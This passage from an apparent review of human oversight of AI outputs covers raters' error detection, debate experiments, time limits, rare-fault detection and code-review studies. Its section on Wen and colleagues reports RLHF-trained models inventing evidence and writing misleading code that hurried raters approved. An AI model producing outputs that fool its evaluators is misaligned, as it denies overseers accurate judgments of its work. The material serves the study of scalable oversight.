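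The kind of error affected detection rates far more than the form did. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that couldn't be spotted without understanding the reporting rules. One value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

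A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, and neither did whether the first three values were all right or all wrong. People who were more skeptical of AI caught more wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Fewer than half of the participants answered the survey on attitudes, and skepticism may be correlated with other traits. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't measure over-reliance in the strict sense.

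### Experts and planted scores

The twelve experts in *EduPanel*, who had already scored the teaching videos themselves, rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, they caught 44% of the 26 altered scores and objected to 10% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, so they distinguished altered scores from correct ones better than chance.

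Raters caught 51% of scores that were too generous, where the AI seemed to have overlooked a fault, and 40% of scores that were too harsh. With only nine generous and 17 harsh scores, the difference could easily be due to chance. Larger errors were easier to spot. Raters caught 29% of the scores that the researchers had moved by two points and 55% of those they had moved by four.

The experts rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Recording their view first protected them fairly well against bad advice, but they also ignored a lot of good advice. In one biology video, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI caught the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

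On scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's view. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Two opposed arguments

A critique gives only the case against an answer. In a debate, two people or AIs each argue for a different answer, and a judge decides between them. Most debate experiments use long stories that the judge has not read, so the judge depends on what the debaters choose to reveal.

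In an early experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write a convincing argument for each of two answers (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Reading both arguments did not help judges choose the right answer. They then added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

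Later experiments compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested both people and AIs in these roles, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested AIs:

| Experiment | Who argued | Judges' accuracy with one adviser | With a debate |
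|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 78% | 88% |

Debate helped when a single adviser could mislead the judge. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time, and adding an opponent made deception harder. The AIs of 2023 were poor at defending wrong answers, so an opponent had less to expose. Judges also thought the AI debaters responded to each other badly and gave weaker evidence than the human debaters.

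Khan and colleagues used stronger models and picked the most persuasive of 16 arguments each time. Their judges had weeks of practice, and the researchers kept 21 of the initial 30 based on agreement and the quality of their explanations. People scored 60% with only the question and the two answers. With a debate they scored 88%, about the same as the 89% scored by other people who had access to the stories. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%.

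The effect of persuasiveness is perhaps the most relevant result for training, although the experiments used AI judges. Judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but they became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Marks that show which quotations are real

In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a dishonest debater could have invented a different plot, and a judge who hadn't read the story would have had no way to know.

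The researchers tested the importance of quotations only with an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo. It was least accurate when debaters could use only arguments, more accurate with arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from the quotations, and the arguments around them gave the dishonest side some help. AI judges also sometimes believed quotations labeled as unverified, despite their instructions, so a label doesn't guarantee that judges will follow it.

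Checking that quotations match the story exactly doesn't prevent selective quotation. Debate has an advantage because the opponent has read the same story and can quote what was left out, but only if they find it. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually with badly chosen quotations.

The opponent's replies may help judges less than having a second argument does. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared debates to separate arguments for each answer, again using AI judges. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one argument, 62.0% with two separate arguments and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, separate arguments (82.2%) did almost as well as a debate (82.5%).

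These results concern judges who can't read the source. A rater with the relevant paragraph on screen may gain much less from two people arguing about it. An adviser who is wrong half the time is also an easy baseline to beat, because always agreeing with it gives 50% accuracy, much less than always agreeing with an AI that is usually right.

### Confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used that harder standard. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The AI's own answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

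In one experiment, 192 online participants answered four questions, discussed each with a chatbot and then answered again. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no clear benefit. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped when the chatbot was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. Recchia and colleagues say that *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found a similar benefit with AI judges, but that those judges lost accuracy when the AI was right.

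The other experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers gave a first answer, read the AI's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received AI-written research questions, such as "What is the exact translation of 'klaku' in Lojban?"

Final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, so people who each spent roughly 16 hours on research did no better than if they had accepted everything the AI said. A separate group of ten people who used only web search also scored 73%. Experts judged only about 40% of the AI's research questions likely to be useful, which may explain why the questions did not help.

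People were more confident in the AI's answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong. This held even among those who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of the AI's argument raised people's confidence in its conclusion. For example, an answer about contract law might define three terms correctly and then apply the wrong rule. A rater who looks up the definitions will find them correct and may then trust the conclusion. Critiques that point to the weakest step might help more than a general list of things to verify, but this experiment did not test them.

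### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Having raters record a verdict before the AI's view appears, a common suggestion, isn't sufficient protection. The freelancers did this and still became more confident in wrong answers. The experts who rated teaching videos also judged first, and they mostly kept their original scores.

One possible reason for the difference is that the video experts had a stronger basis for their first judgments. They had watched the whole video and formed an opinion. In the chatbot experiment, first answers were right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so participants had little reason to defend them. Judging first may help mainly when raters can reach a reasoned verdict by themselves. None of these studies randomly assigned some people to see the AI's view first, so they did not test the effect of the order.

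Having raters judge each item before they see the AI's help is useful because it records what they thought without it. A developer with gold labels can then count how often the AI turned a wrong verdict into a right one and how often it did the reverse. This takes extra time on each item, but a project could do it for only a sample.

### Why expert and crowd results differ

Experts did not always resist bad AI suggestions. The professional translators rejected most false marks, while the online workers accepted many wrong emissions values. But the video experts missed more than half of the planted scores, and one professional translator accepted nearly four-fifths of the artificial errors.

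No study here gave experts and non-experts the same task, so the effect of expertise is hard to separate from that of the task. A translator can confirm within seconds that a highlighted word is correct by comparing it with the source sentence. The emissions workers did almost as well when they only had to compare a number with a table, but much worse when they had to apply an unfamiliar rule. Judging whether a video suits a particular student is harder still, even for an experienced teacher, because nothing on the screen is enough to determine the answer.

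Expertise probably helps mostly by letting raters check for more errors. Someone who understands emissions accounting can recognize a misapplied rule as easily as others recognize a swapped digit. For raters without that knowledge, an AI's objection is more useful if it includes the rule and the line of the table it applies to.

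## Time limits, long sessions and rare errors

Raters usually judge items one at a time from a queue. The developer decides how many seconds raters get for each item and how many items are in a session, and the model's quality determines how often an item is faulty. A rater using the same screen may catch an error in one queue but miss it in another because of these differences.

### Three minutes to read, ten to check a program

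Wen and colleagues screened the raters who approved the invented journal statistics. They hired 45 people to judge answers about long passages and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially people who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also kept 10 of 20 programmers. Under the three- and ten-minute limits, raters judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

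| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Miss rate, before and after | Rise in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, reward model from public preference votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 14.3 |

RLHF hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. The miss rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per comparison. The programming result has the weakest statistical support. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes with the trained model, but the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

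Both reading models made up evidence, but the original model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The original model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which raters noticed. The trained model argued consistently for one side and made subtler errors about cause and effect. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

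One programming task was to compute simple statistics about a text. The trained model's program passed all four tests that the rater wrote, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Raters also preferred to look first for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading the code and relied on their tests.

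Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect signals. This suggests that the training signal, rather than RLHF itself, made the outputs misleading.

### What the training code left out

Other researchers later tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, although the average passage has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that the shortened text was not enough to determine the right answer in 86–89% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. They scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

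The model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and its reward didn't favor finding it. When the critics repeated the original training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The programming setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics doubted that this setup explained most of the programming result.

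They then reran the version that used public preference votes, this time giving the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the original model's failure to improve, but the choice of model or prompt also affected the result.

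The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and meant to imitate people who can't check a long article in the time available. The team also argued that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still considered the deception unintended because they had neither prompted nor directly rewarded it, but they accepted that intent is a matter of degree.

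The reply is reasonable about hurried raters, but unlike the people in the study, the reward model could not search the passage for a quotation. Hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer the question is harder to defend, and the paper did not mention it.

The critics did not rerun the human study, and the problems they found don't affect the raters' verdicts. People who had the full passage and three minutes approved more of the trained model's wrong answers. The study is therefore still good evidence that some outputs fool hurried raters, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

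The study also can't show how much the time limit contributed, because no group got extra time. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, so they may well have wanted more. Programmers with half an hour might have written harder tests, or just more simple ones.

### When extra time helps

The reading questions came from the *QuALITY* dataset, for which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did vary the time. They recruited 45 crowd workers to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages, some under a strict time limit and some without one. In the timed version, workers first read the question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds with the passage and five more to choose.

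| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds, first round | 39.5% |
| 45 seconds, last round | 58.4% |
| 45 seconds, all rounds | 48.2% |
| 45 seconds, check questions that a quick search could answer | 83.8% |
| No time limit | 91.2% |

The gap between 48.2% and 91.2% is larger than a time limit would usually cause, because the question writers earned a bonus whenever most timed workers got a question wrong. The untimed workers' answers also helped set the gold labels, but that probably matters less, since the majority answer of three new untimed workers was right 93.5% of the time.

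The time limit did far less damage on the check questions. A typical one gave a quotation and asked who had said it, so a worker could find the answer with the browser's search function. Hurried raters may therefore still catch a misquoted sentence but miss an answer based on a misunderstanding of the whole article.

Untimed workers spent about 50–60 minutes on 20 questions about one passage, or around three minutes per question, including the time spent answering three further questions about each one. Wen and colleagues also allowed three minutes, but a rater who gets a different passage each time has to read each one from scratch. Giving one rater all the outputs about a document might therefore help more than a longer limit, at no extra cost. But a rater who misunderstands the document could then get many verdicts wrong. Pang and colleagues guarded against this by reassigning a passage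 whenever a worker disagreed with the question writers on at least 40% of its questions.

A smaller change in the limit had almost no effect on accuracy when Parrish and colleagues tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds before their debate experiment. They ran this test partly because some workers had complained that they couldn't read the arguments in 60 seconds. Accuracy was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. In the main experiment, which allowed 90 seconds, the median worker finished in 54 to 69 seconds, depending on what the screen showed. Workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for each correct answer, which rewarded moving on quickly.

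The two results are compatible, because another 30 seconds allows one or two more searches, while an hour lets a worker read and understand a 5,000-word story, which nobody can do in two minutes. More time probably helps only when it makes a new kind of check possible. Before extending a limit, a developer should ask which check raters are unable to finish.

### Changes during a session

Raters' standards can also shift as they work through a queue. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that people labeling tweets became slightly less likely to call them hateful or offensive as the task went on. It is unclear whether the later labels were worse, since people might have become tired or numb, or might have been too quick to object at the start.

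The previous item also affects ratings. In another of Beck's experiments, people judged a tweet less hateful after seeing a more hateful one than after seeing a milder one. If the same happens with chatbot answers, a single wrong date could look minor after a completely nonsensical answer. Beck recommends putting items in random order. This keeps the contrast from systematically favoring one model, although individual verdicts still depend on what came before. Random order conflicts with active learning, which prioritizes the items whose labels would most improve the model being trained.

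Practice, by contrast, can improve raters' skill, as with the practiced fact-checkers. Parrish and colleagues' workers became about four percentage points more accurate between their first ten and last ten tasks, and Pang and colleagues' timed workers improved much more over several rounds. A rater could become better at finding errors and more reluctant to report them at the same time. Items with known answers, spread through the session, would separate these two effects, which a simple count of objections would not do.

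### Rare targets are easier to miss

Airport screeners look for weapons that almost no passenger carries. Psychologists have studied this problem with visual search tasks, in which people report whether a target, such as a letter T among many Ls, is present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an influential 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, a pattern researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

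*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity did not clearly change. Professional radiologists and security officers showed about the same shift as novices, and time limits made no clear difference. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, and the researchers had usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The average may therefore be too high, but the direction of the shift was very consistent.

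A leading explanation is that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before calling something a target and give up searching sooner. Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. Someone who stops looking and clicks "nothing there" misses targets without raising false alarms, which can look partly like a higher threshold for evidence.

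Raising the threshold can even be the best strategy for a rater who is paid for accuracy. In signal detection theory, if a share *p* of the items is faulty, the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts is:

threshold = ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / d′

For a hypothetical rater with a d′ of 1.5, as in the earlier 100-answer example, this gives:

| Share of answers that are faulty | Faulty answers caught | Good answers flagged |
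|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | 43% | 5% |
| 5% | 11% | 0.3% |

This rater is equally perceptive in all three queues. In the last one, the rater misses almost nine in ten faults and still gets 95% of verdicts right. Real people don't know the exact share of faulty answers and probably adjust less than this rater does. But a developer who pays equally for every correct verdict gives raters a reason to overlook rare faults. When 5% of answers are faulty, the developer would have to pay 19 times as much for catching a fault as for correctly passing a good answer to bring the rater's threshold back to where it is when half are faulty.

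### Whether this applies to rating queues

Most of the experiments on raters used a high proportion of faulty items. In several, about half the items were wrong, and even the maze experiments, with 20%, had far more faults than a queue in which one answer in 50 is wrong. If raters miss more faults when faults are rare, as people do with targets in visual search, these studies overstate the catch rate in such a queue. Their estimates of sensitivity should carry over better than their catch rates. The problem may also grow as models improve, because raters will expect faults less as they become rarer.

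However, visual search experiments often provide more feedback than rating work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In studies of road hazards and blood cells, the threshold for reporting a target rose only when people received feedback. Raters who never learn whether they were right may shift less than the laboratory average.

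In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift in the opposite direction and widen a category as clear examples become rare. A rater who hardly ever sees a rude answer might start to flag ones that are merely curt. This seems more likely for judgments with vague boundaries, such as tone or offensiveness. A wrong date is a more definite target that someone has to look for, so visual search results are probably a better guide to errors of that kind, although applying them to paragraphs of text still means extrapolating from letters and X-rays.

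### Breast cancer screening

Mammography is a real-world example of trained raters looking for rare targets, sometimes with AI help. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. A randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden compared readings by two radiologists with AI-supported readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it. False alarms did not increase, so the AI-supported process was better at separating cancers from healthy tissue and did not just make radiologists more willing to flag a scan.

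With four cancers per 1,000 women, an improvement of that size means finding about one more cancer for every 4,000 women. A typical rating experiment has a few hundred items, too few to detect such a small change when faults are this rare. The trial also had a way to discover misses, because some cancers were found between screenings, whereas many wrong chatbot answers are never discovered. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

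AI support also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer, based on interim results. The trial compared two whole ways of working, so it can't show whether the AI reduced the low-prevalence effect or helped in some other way. Looking for tumors also differs from rating a model's output, because training a model on human approval can make its errors harder to see, and tumors don't adapt to radiologists in this way.

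### Planting known faults

A developer can make faults less rare by mixing check items, which have known answers, into the queue. Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection. They add a fictitious weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tell the screener afterwards that it was a test.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. Only short bursts of searching with many targets and feedback improved detection of rare targets, but they also raised false alarms.

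Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the known targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 10% of 250 ordinary displays contained a target. Some participants also saw 50 extra displays, each containing a target and followed by three seconds of feedback. These participants found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no clear change in false alarms. The extra displays raised the overall share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggests that this increase, rather than the feedback, produced the benefit.

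The planted targets helped only if they resembled the real ones. Participants who searched for both a T and an O, but saw only one of these in the extra displays, got no better at finding the other. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, the share of ordinary targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in the extra displays, but they did not inspect more letters before giving up.

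Check items full of wrong dates might therefore teach raters to look for wrong dates without helping them notice selective quotation. A varied set is safer, but it has to include the kinds of fault that matter, and developers can't plant a kind of deception that nobody has recognized yet.

The cost depends on how rare faults are. To raise the share of faulty items from *p* to *q* in a queue of *N* real items, a developer needs this many faulty check items:

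check items = *N* × (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *q*)

In a set of 1,000 answers of which 2% are faulty, raising the faulty share to 10% means adding 89 faulty check items, and raising it to 25% means adding 307. If the 25% share brought the same gain as in the eye-tracking experiment, about 7.6 percentage points, raters would catch one or two more of the 20 real faults. Such a small gain justifies that much extra work only if missing a fault has serious consequences.

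Check items are easier to justify for measuring raters, because that takes fewer of them. Parrish and colleagues made about one task in ten a check item, in which the wrong answer came with an argument or quotation from an unrelated question. They removed workers who scored below 60% after at least five check items in the same condition, which excluded 6.2% of workers. After only five items, a worker who gets 80% of them right in the long run still has a 6% chance of scoring below 60%.

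Passing check questions doesn't mean that a rater can catch difficult faults. The timed workers in Pang and colleagues' study did well on the check questions but got about half of the ordinary questions wrong. Easy check questions identify people who aren't trying. To estimate how many faults raters catch, a project needs check questions as hard as the real faults, and experts with enough time to confirm the answers.

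## Reviewing code: diffs, file order and running the program

In many software teams, a colleague reads each change before it becomes part of the program, on a screen much like the one a rater uses to judge code from an AI model. Software engineers have long measured what reviewers catch by planting bugs in code. A rater can also run a program to see what it does, which isn't possible with prose.

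### What a diff leaves out

A diff usually shows the old version of the changed lines on the left and the new version on the right, with a few unchanged lines around them. An error may depend on code that the diff leaves out. Suppose a change makes a function return prices in cents instead of euros, and an unchanged file that prints invoices still treats them as euros. Every line in the diff is fine, so to find the error, the reviewer has to think to search for other code that uses the function.

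Errors can be hard to see when the relevant lines are far apart, even if the diff includes them all. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli studied such bugs, which they call delocalized defects, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Fifty developers, nearly all of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. The diffs showed at most four unchanged lines above and below each change. Reviewers could expand this to the whole method (a named block of code). They could not open the rest of the program, but they did not need to see it to find the bugs.

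One planted bug was in code for moving a table column. A method takes the column's old position first and its new position second, but a line in another file calls it with the two reversed. Each line looks correct by itself, so a reviewer has to remember one while reading the other.

| Change | Files | Lines shown in the new version | All bugs caught | Delocalized bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
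| Small | 2 | 31 | 59% | 76% |
| Large, mostly moved code | 7 | 490 | 35% | 35% |
| Large, new search feature | 7 | 233 | 35% | 21% |

The bugs differed between changes, so the fairest comparison uses only the swapped-position bugs. The small change had one, which reviewers caught 76% of the time. One of the large changes had two, which reviewers caught 38% and 32% of the time. The small change always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the gap. But the small change took only about eight minutes on average, and the gap was about as wide for reviewers who reviewed the large change with the swaps immediately afterwards.

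Forty-five of the developers also took a memory test, in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to catch more delocalized bugs (a correlation of 0.24), but scores were almost unrelated to the number of other bugs caught. Time spent reviewing was more strongly correlated with catching delocalized bugs (0.44), although people who took longer may also have been more conscientious.

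These results suggest that a tool should put related lines near each other, so that reviewers have less to remember. Baum and colleagues tested this by comparing orders that grouped related parts of a change with orders that scattered them. They had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but only 50 finished, so they could not draw a reliable conclusion.

### The same bug in the first or the last file

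GitHub and Gerrit, two widely used review tools, list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers read them in that order. In slides on reviewers' behavior, Bacchelli (2022) cites a finding that more than half of reviews began with the first file shown.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined whether file order affects code review, first with project records and then with an experiment. The records came from 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers can review) in 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 of the pull requests had a review comment from a person. Files later in the list tended to receive fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests. The correlation between position and comments was weak, at −0.20.

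Shape of Code's blog post *impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), which apparently uses the same data, estimates the decline at 16% for each successive file but describes its model as a rough guide. The post also raises the possibility that an unrelated process explains the pattern, since the data do not include each file's importance.

To test this, Fregnan and colleagues wrote a change with five files of similar length and planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the 106 participants, so each bug appeared in both positions. None of the participants knew in advance that the code contained planted bugs.

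One bug was in a function that set a customer's discount. Its documentation specified 10% off for membership levels 2 to 4, but the code checked whether the level was greater than 2 instead of at least 2. The other bug was in a list of shipping rates by country. Because a "break" instruction was missing, the program applied the British rate and then doubled the result.

| Planted bug | Caught when its file came first | Caught when its file came last |
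|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Position made a clear difference only for the discount bug. The paper reports this as 64% lower odds, which is easy to misread. Odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who didn't, so they fell from 34/22 (1.55) to 18/32 (0.56). The chance of finding the bug fell by 25 percentage points, a relative drop of about 41%. If half of reviewers would otherwise catch a bug, 64% lower odds would mean that about 26% catch it.

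Later papers have misreported this result. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) says that developers were 64% less likely to detect bugs in the last file, which overstates the drop. It says elsewhere that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. That is close to the measured figure for the discount bug (69%), but it doesn't hold for the missing "break".

The experiment's estimates are imprecise. The true gap for the discount bug could plausibly be from about 6 to 43 percentage points. For the missing "break", it could be from 10 points in the opposite direction to 28 points in the same direction, so position may affect that bug too.

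Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two bugs take different amounts of effort to find. An experienced programmer can recognize a missing "break" as a familiar pattern, without understanding what the program is for. To catch the discount bug, a reviewer has to read the documentation and compare it with the code. One participant who missed it said that "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code". If this explanation is right, showing a file late does the most harm to the checks that take the most work. That fits the cost-benefit account, but the explanation is still a guess because it rests on only two bugs.

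The researchers counted the bugs reviewers found but not their false alarms, so reviewers could have looked less carefully at the last file or become less willing to write another comment. Records of what was on the screen suggest that they looked less, since the first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1.

After seeing the answers, 73% of participants said that the file's position had not influenced whether they found the discount bug. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, 63.9% of 1,355 developers were concerned that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs. The surveyed developers were considering reviews in general, and that is perhaps easier than admitting that a file's position affected one's own work. People with complaints about file order may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

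### What project records show about later bugs

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a larger study of project records, examined 330,343 reviewed pull requests from 182 projects to see whether files lower in the list were more likely to need a bug fix afterwards. Each pull request had at least two files.

For each file, they looked at the next pull request that changed it. If that pull request's description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error", they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. By this measure, reviews missed a bug in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in position 30.

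The analysis covers files that developers later changed again, so these percentages are closer to the share of follow-up changes that were bug fixes. They don't mean that more than half of reviewed files contain bugs. A manual check of 384 descriptions confirmed that the keywords identify bug fixes well, but it did not establish that the bugs were present at the earlier review or that a reviewer could have seen them.

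The difference between positions is much smaller than in the experiment. The odds of a later fix were about 1.2 times as high in position 30 as in position 1, while the odds of missing the discount bug were 2.75 times as high in the last file as in the first. One reason is that the experiment guaranteed there was a bug to miss, while many files in a real project have no bugs, so their position can't affect whether one is missed.

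Suppose 5% of changed files contain a bug that a reviewer could catch, and the catch rate falls from 61% in the first file to 36% in the last. Bugs would then escape review in 2.0% of first files and 3.2% of last files. The 25-point drop in the catch rate would raise the share of files with an escaped bug by only 1.2 points, even if the records identified every bug correctly. Errors in the records would make the difference even harder to detect, as would bugs that reviewers catch equally well in any position.

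The records also can't show that position caused the increase, and Rahman and colleagues call it an association. A file can be in position 30 only if the pull request has at least 30 files, so late positions come from large changes. Alphabetical order sorts files by folder, which may put particular kinds of code near the end. If those files need more repairs anyway, the later-bug rate would rise toward the end of the list even if reviewers read every file with equal care.

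The size of the pull request had a larger association with later bugs, but the rate fell and then rose as size increased. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another possible explanation is that small pull requests often repair bug-prone files, which soon need another repair.

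Each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. With ten additional files, the odds are about 60% lower, so a 30% chance of a comment would drop to 15%. Reviewers may pay less attention to each file in larger pull requests, but the odds would also decline if a reviewer read everything and wrote three comments on every pull request, whatever its size.

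Comments are a poor measure of the share of bugs reviewers catch. Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than other files. Reviewers may have recognized that these files were difficult but still missed the bug, or they may have commented on something else, such as style.

### Changing what reviewers look at first

If reviewers pay most attention to the first file, a tool could put the riskiest file there. This may shift attention between files more than it increases the total. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues had developers read a change's tests before its main code. According to a summary in a later paper from the same group, they found more bugs in the tests and as many as usual in the main code, but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the main code.

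A project with several raters per change could show each rater the files in a different order. Each rater would still neglect some files, but they wouldn't all neglect the same ones. None of these experiments tested this.

A comment from an earlier reviewer can also direct attention. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether such a comment makes people overlook other kinds of bug. Thirty-eight developers reviewed a change with three planted bugs. Two would crash the program if it received a missing value, a problem reviewers often don't check for, and the third made the program return a wrong result. Some developers saw a comment that pointed out one of the missing-value bugs, and the researchers measured whether they found the other two.

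| Remaining bug | Caught with the comment | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Other missing-value bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

The comment made developers about five times as likely to find the other missing-value bug. (The paper's figure of 12 times is again an odds ratio.) The lower catch rate for the wrong result could easily be due to chance, but with so few people it could also be a real loss. Another 47 developers reviewed a different change, with a comment about a kind of bug that reviewers usually look for. That comment made no clear difference to what they found.

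Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers to check for things they would otherwise forget. An AI-written critique might also remind raters to check for the kind of fault it describes, which could help them find others of that kind that the AI missed. Similarly, planted targets in the visual search experiments improved detection only of similar targets. But the comment in this experiment was correct, and a critique that invents a bug could lead raters to look for more bugs that don't exist.

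### Running the discount function

In the diff, the discount bug is a single wrong comparison sign. Someone who runs the function doesn't have to notice the sign, only that a discount is wrong:

| Membership level | Discount in the documentation | Discount from the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% |

A level 2 customer who buys something for $100 pays $100 instead of $90. The rater still needs the documentation to know that this is wrong, but comparing a 0% discount with a 10% discount takes much less programming knowledge than checking the code.

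But the bug appears at only one level. A rater could reasonably try levels 1, 3 and 5, see three correct discounts and become more confident in a faulty program. Wen and colleagues' raters had a similar problem with programs that passed the few simple tests they wrote. Running a program therefore helps mainly when the rater picks an input that exposes the bug.

### Letting people choose the correct output

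Software can pick the input. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, used this idea to have people judge database queries that they could not read. Given a question such as "How old is the youngest person?", the method works as follows:

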